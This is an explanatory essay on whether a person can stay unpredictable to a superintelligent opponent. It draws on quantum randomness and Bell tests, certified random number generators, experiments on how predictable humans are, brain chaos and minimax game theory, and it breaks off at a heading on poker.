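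Albrecht and Phillips go much further and claim that every successful practical use of probability rests on quantum fluctuations. Their example is a coin toss. The timing of the nerve signal that triggers the toss varies by about a millisecond, probably because the number of open channels in the nerve cells fluctuates as water molecules jostle them. After allowing for the motion of the hand and a similar uncertainty in the catch, they find that the coin's rotation varies by about half a turn. They therefore regard the result of the toss as a quantum event.

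Their coin is unusual, however. It is a centimetre across, spins more than 600 times a second and leaves the hand at 10 metres per second, fast enough to rise about 5 metres. The guard's coin turned 20 times a second, so the same timing error would change its rotation by only about 0.014 of a turn, far less than the quarter turn needed to change the result. Albrecht and Phillips acknowledge that they have probably neglected significant factors, and random variation in the force of the thumb could matter more than timing. But even a quantum event in the guard's nerves would not prevent a prediction based on the cameras, because the event would be over before the coin left her hand.

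The physicist Sean Carroll proposed a counterexample to the general claim. People could bet on the millionth digit of π, which none of them knows and which has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. Albrecht and Phillips reply that such a bet is fair only if whoever picks the digit's position does so without regard to its value, and that quantum noise in that person's brain, or in a roulette wheel, supplies this independence. They concede that a single purely classical example would refute them. The guard doesn't need to settle this argument. If her opponent knew she was using the millionth digit of π, the opponent could calculate it, so any protection would have to come from how she chose the digit's position.

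### How a Bell test works

All these calculations assume that quantum uncertainty is more than ignorance. Einstein suspected that a more complete theory would remove it. Nobody can rule that out by examining a list of results, because a list that looks random may follow a hidden rule. In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test a large class of such rules by comparing measurements made in two places.

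In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), computer scientist Scott Aaronson presents the test as a game for two partners, Alice and Bob. They may agree on any plan beforehand, but they can't communicate once play begins. Each receives a random question, 0 or 1, and answers 0 or 1. They win if their answers differ when both questions are 1, or match in the other three cases.

No plan made in advance wins more than three-quarters of the time on average. Suppose Alice and Bob write down their answers to both questions before they separate. To win when Alice's question is 0, both of Bob's answers must match her answer to 0. To win when her question is 1 and his is 0, her answer to 1 must match his answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so Alice and Bob lose when both questions are 1. Tossing coins to choose between plans doesn't help, because every plan loses in at least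 one of the four cases.

The partners can do better if each has one of a pair of entangled particles, which share a single quantum state. Each partner measures their particle in one of two ways, depending on the question, and uses the result as the answer. With the right measurements, they win about 85% of the time. Physicists usually report the score as *S* = 8*w* − 4, where *w* is the share of games won. Partners who rely only on a plan made in advance can score at most 2, while quantum theory allows up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

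In a real Bell test, two measuring stations take the place of the partners. The experimenters place them so far apart, and measure so quickly, that no signal at the speed of light could carry one station's question to the other in time. In *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, Del Santo and Gisin (2026) review decades of such experiments, including several that closed all the major loopholes, and conclude that no local hidden-variable model can describe nature. In these models, the particles carry instructions from their common source, and nothing done at one station affects the other. The limit of 2 applies whether the instructions fix the results completely or only set the odds.

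Two possibilities remain. Something might pass between the particles faster than light, or the choice of questions might have been linked to the particles' instructions from the start. Physicists have made the first harder to accept. If such influences exist and travel at a finite speed, experiments indicate that they travel at least about 10,000 times faster than light. Del Santo and Gisin describe a theorem that any finite-speed influence that reproduced all the quantum results would let people send signals faster than light. Nobody has yet done the experiment with three or more parties needed to test this.

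A high score also limits what an eavesdropper can know. *Extensive search of Shannon entropy-based randomness certification protocols* (2025) explains that a Bell violation caps an adversary's guessing probability, whatever is inside the measuring devices. For the game above, quantum theory gives the cap

*p* ≤ ½ + ½ √(2 − *S*²/4)

At *S* = 2, the cap is 1, so it offers no protection. It falls to 0.6 at *S* = 2.8 and to 0.5 at the quantum maximum. The guard can therefore learn something from the score about what her opponent could know, which she couldn't learn from a count of heads and tails.

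### Whether any further information could help

The cap assumes quantum theory, but a superintelligence might discover a better theory. Even if that theory couldn't predict the result exactly, it might improve the guess from, say, 50% to 75%. In *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, Colbeck and Renner (2010) prove, under certain assumptions, that no additional information of any kind could improve the guess.

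The argument uses a longer version of Bell's game. Alice and Bob share many pairs of particles, prepared so that measurements along the same direction always agree and measurements along opposite directions always disagree. They use 20 directions, each turned 9 degrees from the last. Alice measures along the odd-numbered directions and Bob along the even-numbered ones. Results in neighbouring directions differ only 0.6% of the time. The first and last directions are 171 degrees apart, so their results agree only 0.6% of the time.

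Suppose the opponent has extra information that makes it expect "up" from Alice's first measurement. Bob's neighbouring measurement almost always agrees with hers, so it must lean towards "up" by nearly as much. The same reasoning carries the lean along the chain to the last direction. But that result is almost always the opposite of Alice's first, so it must also lean towards "down". Both can be true only if the lean is very small. The 20 small failure rates add up to 0.12, and the opponent's average guessing probability can exceed 0.5 by at most half that sum, so it is at most 0.56. With 200 directions the limit is 0.506, and it approaches 0.5 as the steps become finer. Quantum theory allows steps as fine as one likes, so the extra information can't raise the opponent's average guessing probability above 0.5.

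A further part of the proof extends the result from these special pairs to any measurement on a system in a fully specified quantum state. This part assumes that quantum theory correctly describes the first stages of a measurement, when the apparatus becomes entangled with whatever it measures. Colbeck and Renner also require the extra information to be accessible at any time and to behave the same way whenever and wherever someone looks at it, so they do not exclude facts that nobody could ever look up.

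Colbeck and Renner's most disputed assumption is that experimenters can choose measurements freely, meaning that a choice can be independent of everything except what it could have influenced without exceeding the speed of light. This does not require human free will, since, as Aaronson points out, dice-throwing machines could make the choices in a Bell test. Del Santo and Gisin explain that the assumption is stronger than the independence Bell's theorem needs, and that critics object because it excludes some hidden-variable models that Bell's theorem allows. Defenders reply that it matches what Bell meant by a free variable. Other critics say that generalizing the result to arbitrary measurements relies on an unstated assumption about how an extended theory would represent the measuring process.

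*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that Colbeck and Renner never make clear what counts as an extension of quantum theory. It argues that a theory with a real predictive advantage would have to violate standard quantum predictions in some circumstances. This narrows what their theorem achieves, but it also means that an agent with such an advantage would have found conditions in which quantum theory fails, which no experiment has yet done.

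The free-choice assumption is awkward in a thought experiment about predicting choices. Colbeck and Renner note that a device able to guess an experimenter's settings beforehand would refute it, and the guard's opponent may be such a device. If she chose the settings for a Bell test by whim, an opponent that could predict her whims could have prepared the particles to match. She would need to take the settings from another source that the opponent could not fully predict.

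### What the readings of quantum theory allow

Physicists agree on how to calculate quantum probabilities but disagree about what happens when a measurement gives one result. The main interpretations differ widely on whether that result exists before the measurement, but much less on whether someone inside the world could know it in advance.

Under collapse interpretations of quantum mechanics, the usual view, whether the atom decays is random. The outcome is not yet settled at dusk, so the opponent cannot discover it then.

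According to the many-worlds reading, the atom decays in one branch of the world and survives in another, so the guard goes north in one and south in the other. The opponent could calculate all of this with certainty, but that wouldn't help it decide where to send its forces. If it sends them north, they find the site unguarded in one branch and meet the guard in the other. Lev Vaidman's "sleeping pill" experiment, which *Probability and the Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory* discusses, shows how someone in such a world can still be ignorant of something. A person takes a sleeping pill before a quantum coin toss, and helpers carry the sleeper to one of two rooms depending on the result. On waking, each of the sleeper's two successors can know everything about the experiment except which room they are in.

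Bohm's theory restores a single outcome. Particles always have exact positions, a wave guides their motion, and their starting positions determine every result. But to match quantum statistics, those positions must be spread according to the quantum odds, and an observer who tries to learn more about them disturbs the wave. Aaronson describes the theory as pushing all the randomness back to the beginning of time, and says its determinism has no consequences for prediction. The opponent could therefore believe that what the atom would do was fixed long ago and still be unable to find it out. The theory also violates Colbeck and Renner's free-choice assumption, because its hidden positions respond instantly to distant measurements.

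Superdeterminism instead avoids the conclusion of Bell's theorem by denying its assumption that the measurement settings are independent of the particles. Nature could then be deterministic without influences that travel faster than light. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft supports this view and speculates that an undiscovered theory will explain how the settings and particles are linked. Aaronson replies that every particle, instrument and brain might have to be part of a conspiracy that leaves almost no trace, and that a determinism compatible with any possible discovery explains nothing. The conspiracy would also have to be nearly complete, since Del Santo and Gisin report that physicists can still demonstrate a Bell violation if the settings have an arbitrarily small degree of independence.

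Superdeterminism is the most worrying of these readings for the guard. It alone doesn't give the opponent a way to predict the atom, and nobody has shown how to extract the supposed pattern. But the theory 't Hooft hopes for might provide a way, and the theorems above can't rule it out because they assume the independence he denies. The guard's confidence that the atom is unpredictable therefore depends partly on a judgement that such a theory is very unlikely.

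### Certified random numbers

The guard can't tell by looking at a device whether its numbers come from quantum measurements or from a list stored in it. Several recent experiments produced numbers along with evidence that they were unpredictable. The strength of that evidence depends on the assumptions made about the adversary in each experiment.

The public beacon described earlier, which releases 512 bits at a time, uses a Bell test. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024), in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, sent entangled photons to two stations 110 metres apart in Boulder, Colorado. In its first 40 days, the system succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, and software errors caused most of the failures. The raw results contain only about one certified bit of randomness for every 3,300 trials, so a computer condenses the results of millions of trials into a short,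 almost perfectly uniform string. The system is much faster than an earlier loophole-free experiment. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) reports that the earlier experiment produced 1,024 bits from about 55 million trials.

To certify that the raw results were unpredictable, Kavuri and colleagues assume that no signal travels faster than light, that the settings are independent of the devices, that their clocks and distances are accurate, and that the recording equipment is secure and records accurately. None of these assumptions limits the adversary's computing power, so this part of the certificate would hold against a superintelligence. The beacon's audit trail is weaker because it relies on cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of data that are extremely hard to forge, but not impossible for an opponent with unlimited computing power.

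Another approach uses a quantum computer that the user doesn't trust. In *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, Liu and colleagues (2025) sent challenge circuits over the internet to a 56-qubit machine, checked its answers on several supercomputers, and certified 71,313 bits of entropy. They reasoned that an ordinary computer would need too long to fake the answers, so answers that arrive quickly and pass the check must come from quantum measurements. They claim security only against a restricted class of realistic near-term adversaries. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) reports a related experiment on a 98-qubit machine. Its method is secure only if the samples arrive too quickly for classical simulation. A superintelligence with unlimited computing power could simulate the circuits immediately and send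 back answers it had chosen itself, so neither certificate would help the guard.

The free-choice assumption requires ordinary Bell-test generators to have perfectly random settings, which seems circular in a device meant to produce randomness. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) describes an ETH Zurich experiment that avoided this requirement. The experiment started from an imperfect source and used a Bell test to turn its output into nearly perfect randomness. Its two superconducting qubits sat at opposite ends of a 30-metre cooled tube, which light would take a tenth of a microsecond to cross. ScienceAlert's *Physicists Just Achieved 'Perfect Randomness' For The First Time Ever* reports more than a billion trials in about nine hours. Renato Renner, who proved the theorem with Colbeck, helped lead the project.

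Renner calls the resulting bits "really perfectly random", but the claim still rests on assumptions. Cohen explains in *ETH Zurich scientists create perfect randomness for the first time* that the method starts with a source that is only somewhat random, and that no purely classical method could make its bits perfect. The opponent may know a good deal about the settings, but there must be a limit to how well it can predict them, because the Bell test would prove nothing if it knew every setting beforehand. This requirement is much weaker than perfectly free choices, so an opponent that could predict the settings fairly well might still be unable to predict the bits.

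She doesn't need a certificate to use a radioactive atom, which is just as unpredictable without one. Certification matters when she has to rely on a device that someone else may have built or altered.

### Known odds and unknown odds

Even if nothing can predict the atom's decay, the opponent can know its odds to many decimal places. Aaronson distinguishes this kind of uncertainty from what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where people have no agreed way to assign a probability. He notes that almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average three weeks from now will be even, but reasonable people could disagree widely about the chance of contact with an extraterrestrial civilization within 500 years. More records of past cases would not settle that disagreement.

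Aaronson thinks quantum randomness does not help explain free will. A radioactive nucleus is not free just because nobody can say when it will decay, especially as physicists can predict almost exactly what share of a large sample will decay in a given time. He looks instead for events whose odds are also unknowable, and tentatively suggests what he calls freebits. These are quantum states that reach us from the early universe and pass through nothing on the way that is large enough for a predictor to measure without disturbing it. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a predictor could not learn a freebit's odds by examining duplicates. Chaos in the brain might amplify freebits enough to affect decisions. Aaronson does not claim that freebits exist, and he says the idea would fail if physicists could trace every quantum state around us to a measurable source.

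The guard is better off basing her choice on the atom than on a freebit. Suppose she used a freebit, and the most anyone could know was that her chance of going north was between 10% and 30%. The opponent could not calculate the exact odds, but if it attacked the north, it would find the site open at least 70% of the time. If she instead used an atom with an even chance of decaying within the minute, the opponent would gain nothing from knowing the exact odds.

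## What the person still gives away

Even if nobody can predict the atom, the guard still decides whether to consult it and whether to act on the result, and her opponent can study how she makes decisions. How much the opponent would learn depends on how predictable people are. This is easiest to measure when people try to be random without a device, and even primitive machines have predicted their choices better than chance.

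### Early guessing machines

In the early 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs each built a machine that played matching pennies against their colleagues. Two players secretly choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Hagelbarger's 1956 paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, suggests that a machine able to adjust to changing circumstances would suit the telephone industry, which serves large numbers of people with changing needs.

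*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes both designs. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations, depending on whether it had won or lost each of its last two plays and whether it had switched sides between them. For each situation, a counter recorded whether repeating the last choice or switching would have won recently. If the machine had won the last two times it was in that situation, it followed the counter. If it had won only one of them, it followed the counter three times in four, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

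Shannon's simpler machine used about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, but defined them from the human player's side, such as losing, switching and losing again. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) reprints the part of his memo that lists them. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine predicted that they would do it again. Otherwise it moved at random. Shannon remarked, as quoted in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, that this was closer to Edgar Allan Poe's story "The Purloined Letter", in which a player wins by reading the opponent, than to game theory.

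The machine had 16 bits of memory, two for each of eight situations. It beat every challenger, according to a South China Morning Post review of William Poundstone's book *How to Predict the Unpredictable*. It also beat Hagelbarger's machine by about 55 to 45 over several thousand games. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both machines in software and got almost the same score. They also wrote a program that searches the opponent's whole history for the longest pattern matching the latest plays, and it beat both older designs. It usually beat people too, but they published no scores because the results varied so much from person to person.

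None of these methods would work against the atom. In a student project called *Mind Reader*, Satat combined 26 predictors, including versions of Shannon's and Hagelbarger's, and gave more weight to those that had predicted best so far. He then had a computer play random choices against the program until one side reached 500 points. The final score was 500 to 497, so the program guessed wrong about half the time, and no predictor did noticeably better than the others.

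### Random digits as a fingerprint

Psychologists broadly agree that people fall into predictable patterns when they try to be random, as Angelike and Musch (2024) note in *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences*. Schulz, Schmalbach and colleagues (2012) tested how predictable people are in *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences*. They asked 20 students to produce 300 random digits from 1 to 9, one per second, and another 300 after a seven-minute rest, then used the patterns in one series to predict the other. Their program also counted near matches, because people tend to reuse a favourite pattern with a digit inserted, dropped or swapped.

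Guessing a digit from 1 to 9 at random would be right 11% of the time. Always guessing the person's favourite digit raised this to 14%, and taking the previous seven digits into account raised it to 27%. Success rates for individuals ranged from 14% to 46%. A truly random digit has 3.2 bits of unpredictability, but a 27% success rate leaves only 1.9 bits, and the most predictable student's digits had 1.1. These estimates of unpredictability may still be too high, because a better program might have found more patterns.

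Nearly everyone shares some habits. For example, people avoid saying the same digit three times in a row, although a random series of 300 digits would contain three or four such runs on average. An opponent can exploit these habits without knowing anything about the individual. But the program predicted a student's digits better from that student's own earlier series than from somebody else's, so people also have habits of their own.

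These personal habits are distinctive enough to identify people. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) analysed two series of 300 digits from each of 115 people. By their measure, two series from the same person were more alike than two series from different people 96.5% of the time. The method worked almost as well for the 20 people who came back a week later, though a moderate decline could go undetected in a group that small. Birth dates, telephone numbers and postal codes did not explain the patterns. The researchers concluded that each person probably has their own procedure for producing random numbers.

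Five minutes of the guard's attempts at randomness might therefore help an opponent predict her a week later. But the students had to produce a digit every second, which strains memory and encourages habits, while she makes one choice a night. The experiments do not show whether a day between choices would make her less predictable.

### Playing against a program that learns

People might do better when they can see that an opponent is predicting them and can change their behaviour. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, tested this with 52 students, who each played 300 rounds for money. Their program ran several simple models. One predicted the player's next move from the last round, another from the last two rounds, and so on, usually up to five. In each round, the program used the model that had scored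 best over the previous few rounds.

It beat more than 95% of the players. In its most one-sided match, it won 198 rounds, drew 55 and lost 47, but that score was unusual. Against eleven of the students, a version with ten models won only about 36 more rounds than it lost on average. The best model varied greatly from player to player, but trying to choose the right one for each player did not clearly help. The model that used the previous four rounds would have finished about 48 rounds ahead on average against the same students' moves, although nobody could have known beforehand that it would do best.

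Players also shared a slight preference for rock, which they chose in about 107 of the 300 rounds. *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* reports the same tendency and notes that some participants mistakenly thought rock was stronger.

In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (2025), Arai, Jacob and colleagues had a larger group play online. They excluded players who seemed inattentive, which left 298. Their program used the last two rounds to predict each move and adjusted itself after every round. On average, players lost 15 more rounds than they won, with a standard deviation of 28. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, about three in ten players finished ahead. Someone playing truly at random would break even on average and finish more than 28 rounds behind only about one time in 40.

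Arai and colleagues think people stay competitive by abruptly changing the rule they follow. A player might copy the program's last move for a few rounds and then start playing whatever beats it. Each change makes the program's recent learning useless, and the player briefly regains the advantage. But each player had a characteristic set of rules, so a more capable opponent could learn that set and look for a pattern in the changes.

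These results give a minimum for how predictable people are. The programs had little memory and almost no information about the players beyond their moves. A superintelligence that had watched the guard for years would presumably do better, but the experiments can't show how much.

### The average person and the individual

Other models are designed to predict human choices in general. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Nature*, 2025) trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices made by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing psychological models did.

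*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur performs remarkably well but raises theoretical concerns about it. Binz and colleagues present the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and the dispute is over whether a model that reproduces human behaviour must also work in some way like the human mind. The guard's opponent can ignore this dispute because it needs only accurate predictions, whether or not they come from a realistic model of her mind.

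A model can predict people in general without being able to predict a particular person. Suppose that a thousand guards face the same choice each night and that about 500 of them go north. Each guard might be tossing a coin, or half of them might always go north while the other half always go south. An opponent that knew only the totals would be right about each guard half the time in either case. If it also had a record of each guard's past nights, it could predict every guard perfectly if they had fixed routes, but would still be right only half the time if they tossed coins.

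A model's high score on large groups may therefore be little evidence of how predictable the guard is. Her opponent could start with a general model and adjust it using her own record. The digit program likewise did better when it had a person's own earlier series. The guard's record would help only to the extent that she had habits and kept them.

### Whether the brain is already a random source

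A superintelligence might also study the guard's brain directly. If her brain amplifies microscopic noise until the noise determines her decisions, she is a random source herself and may not need the atom. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) looks for evidence of chaos at each scale, from molecules to whole brains.

Single nerve cells can behave chaotically. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's equations for the squid's giant axon, a nerve fibre, can produce steady, periodic or chaotic activity. Experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour, though some used electrical or chemical conditions unlike those in a living animal. One nerve cell in the spiny lobster operates close to the boundary between periodic and chaotic firing.

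Connecting nerve cells can create chaos or remove it. In one network of cells from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the cells' state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. At that rate, an error would grow a millionfold in a fifth of a second or less. In another experiment, individual cells stopped being chaotic once they joined a network.

Sensory systems switch between periodic and chaotic behaviour. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds in the same way to every flash. Above nine flashes a second, its response repeats only every second flash, and above 12, every fourth. Above 15, the response becomes chaotic, and people say the light flickers. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smells is normally chaotic, but it becomes periodic when the animal recognises a smell.

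The evidence for the whole brain is less clear. A scalp electrode picks up the activity of millions of cells at once, and researchers disagree about whether normal recordings show chaos or some form of noise. The chaos is clear during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict or control a human brain, which may well be right. But the guard only needs to know whether noise decides if she goes north or south tonight. For noise to decide that, an atomic disturbance would have to grow at every scale between molecules and behaviour. If the activity at one of those scales were not chaotic, the disturbances below it would average out. Computers rely on this averaging. Their atoms jostle at random, but each bit stays at 0 or 1, so the same program gives the same result every time.

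AI Impacts argues that no scale in the brain always works like this. It thinks an unbroken chain of chaos is likely in at least some important part of the brain in some circumstances, but admits that this is hard to show. Quantum effects seem to matter in some living things, such as certain birds that appear to sense the Earth's magnetic field through the quantum states of electrons in their eyes. But AI Impacts knows of no evidence that anything similar happens in the human brain.

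Even if physical noise changes the guard's brain activity, her decision may still be predictable. AI Impacts argues elsewhere that the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. But two copies of the guard could differ in the firing of millions of nerve cells and still both go north, because both remember that last night's alarm came from there. Noise seems more likely to determine her choice when her reasons are evenly balanced.

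A delay between deciding and acting also helps the opponent. If noise in her brain settles the decision at noon and she acts at dusk, the decision is already fixed, like the coin under the cup, and the opponent has all afternoon to find out what it is.

The experiments with digits also don't settle whether the brain contains true randomness. The program guessed wrong 73% of the time on average, and its errors might come from such randomness or from patterns it missed. In either case, the students did not produce random sequences when they tried to, despite any noise in their brains.

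### Choices the device leaves to the person

The device only picks from a list. The guard still chooses the options, their probabilities, when to use the device and whether to follow the result. Her opponent might predict any of these choices.

Her list of options gives the opponent information before the device runs. If she lists only the northern and southern sites, the device would keep the opponent from predicting which one she picks, but no result can send her to the checkpoint on the road between them. An opponent that knows how she thinks can predict which options will never occur to her and leave them out of its plans.

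An opponent may learn more from the probabilities she chooses. If she gives the north a 70% chance because she cares more about it, an opponent that guesses north every night will be right about 70% of the time. Unequal odds can still make sense when the sites differ in value.

How often she consults the device matters at least as much. Suppose that the opponent can predict 90% of the choices she makes unaided and that she uses a fair coin for half of all her choices. The opponent is then right

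0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

or 70% of the time. Its success falls in proportion to her use of the coin.

| Share of choices made by the coin | Opponent's success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A quarter | 80% |
| Half | 70% |
| Three-quarters | 60% |
| All | 50% |

These figures assume that the choices she leaves to the coin are as predictable as the others. In practice, people tend to toss a coin when they can't decide, and those choices may already be the hardest to predict. Suppose that on half of all nights the answer seems obvious to her and the opponent is always right, while on the other half she is torn and it is right 80% of the time, which again makes 90% overall. If she uses the coin only when she is torn, the opponent's overall success rate falls to 75%. It falls further, to 65%, if she uses the coin only when the answer seems obvious, because those are the nights when the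 opponent predicts her best.

If an opponent can tell which nights she will leave to the coin, it can wait for a night when she decides for herself. The same problem arose with the cameras that revealed only some tosses.

She may also disobey the coin, which biases the result much as rerunning the pinball machine did. If she always obeys when the coin sends her north but refuses one time in five when it sends her south, she goes north on 60% of nights. If the opponent can also tell which nights she would refuse to go south, perhaps because she has just heard a rumour about the north, it knows she will go north on those nights. The experiments described above do not show how often people would refuse, because none of the human players had to obey a device.

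A fixed routine would close most of these gaps. The guard could consult the atom at the same time every night, even when the answer seems obvious, and have a deputy drive her wherever the result indicates, whatever she says. Everything about her behaviour would then be more predictable except which way the car turns.

### Doing the opposite of a prediction

A person can also defeat a prediction by finding out what it is and doing the opposite. In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a person whose main aim is to prove a predictor wrong. The predictor keeps its prediction secret, but the person has the same information, knows the same laws of behaviour and can calculate just as well. She can therefore work out the prediction herself and do something else. Scriven concluded that such a person would be unpredictable even if her behaviour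 followed fixed laws.

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in "Scriven on Human Unpredictability" (1966) that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the person could finish their calculations. How much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Suppose each has to follow the other's reasoning step by step. If the predictor's calculation takes a million steps, the person needs more than a million, because she has to reproduce it and then act against the answer. But the predictor must then follow those extra steps too, so they can't both finish, however much time they have. With enough of an advantage in speed, the predictor could foresee what the person will do, or the person could escape the prediction, but Scriven's argument needs both of them to complete their calculations.

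The guard would lose this contest because she can't reproduce a superintelligence's calculations. If she guesses what it expects and does the opposite, it can foresee her guess too.

Her position looks better if the opponent has to show her its prediction. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do*, an online essay, argues that if a superintelligence shows someone a formal proof of what they will do, they can make the proof wrong by ignoring it and acting differently. If the guard always does the opposite of what she reads, she goes south after reading "north" and north after reading "south", so neither prediction can come true once she has seen it.

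Readers of the essay objected that people may be wrong about what they can ignore. They also pointed out that an opponent who knows how someone responds to different messages can choose the one that gets the response it wants. Someone who always does the opposite of what is predicted is especially easy to steer. The opponent could tell the guard it expects her in the north, knowing this will send her south, and then attack the north.

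If the guard could read her opponent's final plan, she could go to the right site every time, while a fair coin would send her there only half the time. But she can use the coin without knowing the plan or calculating faster than her opponent, and as long as she obeys the result, nothing the opponent tells her will change where she goes.

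## What an unpredictable choice is worth in a game

If the guard lets a coin decide where she goes, her opponent can't know her destination in advance but can still attack. How much the coin reduces her losses depends on what she could lose at each site and on the odds she sets for the coin. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, gives an exact answer for zero-sum games, in which one side gains whatever the other loses.

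The simplest such game is matching pennies, which Hagelbarger's and Shannon's machines played. Suppose the guard plays it against her opponent for a dollar a round and loses whenever their choices of heads or tails match. An opponent that can predict her choices will win every round. If she tosses a fair coin, either choice the opponent makes will match hers half the time, so she breaks even on average, just as she would against a child who always shows heads.

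Tossing the coin is a mixed strategy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions and lets chance pick one. A pure strategy is a single action chosen with certainty. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows a player's pure strategy can always beat it, but an opponent that knows everything about a fair coin except how it landed gains no advantage.

### The minimax theorem

In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that something similar holds for every two-player zero-sum game in which each side has a finite number of strategies. Suppose the guard uses strategy *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the opponent uses strategy *j* with probability *q*ⱼ, and she receives *A*ᵢⱼ when those two strategies meet. Her average result is

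*V*(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ

and the minimax theorem states that

max*ₚ* min*_q* *V*(*p*, *q*) = min*_q* max*ₚ* *V*(*p*, *q*)

The left side is the most she can secure if she announces her probabilities first and the opponent then picks its best reply. The right side is what she gets if the opponent has to announce first. By the theorem, the two are equal, and game theorists call this common figure the value of the game. A player therefore loses nothing by announcing her odds, as long as they are the right odds, whereas announcing a pure strategy in matching pennies would lose her a dollar.

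Proving that the two sides are equal takes some work, but the reason her guarantee holds is simple. Once she has fixed her probabilities, each of the opponent's strategies gives her a definite average result. However long the opponent reasons, it must use one of those strategies or a mixture of them, and no mixture can be worse for her than the worst strategy in it. She chose her probabilities to make the worst average result as good as possible, so even a cleverer opponent can't push her average below that level.

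This argument relies on two assumptions. The first is that the list of strategies is complete, so the argument doesn't cover an opponent that can attack both sites at once. The second is that the draw is independent of what the opponent does. If she goes north with probability 0.75, she must do so on 75% of the nights when the opponent attacks the north and on 75% of the nights when it attacks the south. Game theory assumes this independence, but whether it holds depends on the physics of the random source.

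### Two sites of unequal value

Suppose the northern site is worth 3 and the southern site is worth 1. The opponent can attack only one of them tonight. The defender loses the attacked site's full value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

If the opponent can predict the guard, she does best to stay at the richer northern site. The opponent then takes the southern one, and she loses 1 a night. Flipping a fair coin would be worse, because it would leave the north open half the time, and she would lose 1.5 a night on average to an opponent that always attacked there.

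To find the best odds, let *p* be the probability that she guards the north. An attack on the north costs her 3(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the south costs her *p*. Raising *p* reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

3(1 − *p*) = *p*, which gives *p* = 0.75

| Guard's plan | Average loss if the north is the target | Average loss if the south is the target | Worst case |
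|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always south | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| North with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

She can get these odds by tossing two coins and going south only if both land tails, or by giving the radioactive atom two half-lives to decay instead of one.

The opponent's best plan is to attack the north one time in four and the south three times in four, which inflicts an average loss of 0.75 whichever site she guards. It mostly attacks the poorer site because she mostly guards the richer one. She can hold the average loss to 0.75 and the opponent can force it up to 0.75, so that is the value of the game. Even a superintelligence that knows her exact odds can't push the average loss any higher.

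She still loses on average, but the random source cuts her loss from 1 to 0.75 a night, a saving of 0.25. For sites worth *a* and *b*, where *b* is the smaller, the same algebra gives a saving of *b*²/(*a* + *b*). She would save 1 a night if both sites were worth 2, but only 0.0025 if they were worth 3.9 and 0.1, because she would then almost always guard the richer site anyway.

The best odds are also far from the most unpredictable ones. With the best odds, an opponent who guesses "north" every night is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% if she tosses a fair coin, yet the fair coin could double her losses. The guessing probability measures how hard she is to predict but doesn't include what either side loses from a wrong guess.

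The guarantee applies only to the average loss, and the loss on a single night can be much larger. A guard who always stays in the north never loses more than 1, whereas one who mixes will lose 3 on a quarter of the nights when the north is the target. If losing the north even once would be a catastrophe, 3 understates the loss. If the loss is 1,000 instead, she should guard the north 99.9% of the time.

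### Why chess needs no coin

Chess is also a two-player zero-sum game, but a perfect player would have no use for randomness because both players see the whole board and move in turn. In principle, one can start from the final positions, where the rules give the result, and work backward one move at a time, assuming that the player to move always picks the best result available. Working back to the opening position would show whether perfect play leads to a win for one side or a draw. Nobody has done this because chess has far too many positions, but an agent with unlimited computing power could.

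In chess or Go, a player who tosses a coin between two moves gets the average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the better move. Keeping the choice secret until the last second doesn't help either, because the opponent sees the move before replying. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes the right thing to do in these games as conceptually simple: choose the move that leads to the most valuable position. Finding that move takes knowledge, which a coin can't supply.

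Human chess players vary their openings to avoid what an opponent has prepared for. This works because people can prepare only a few openings well, but a superintelligence would be equally ready for all of them. A perfect random source would not help the guard if she had to defend her sites by beating the superintelligence at chess.

### Poker and the odds of a bluff

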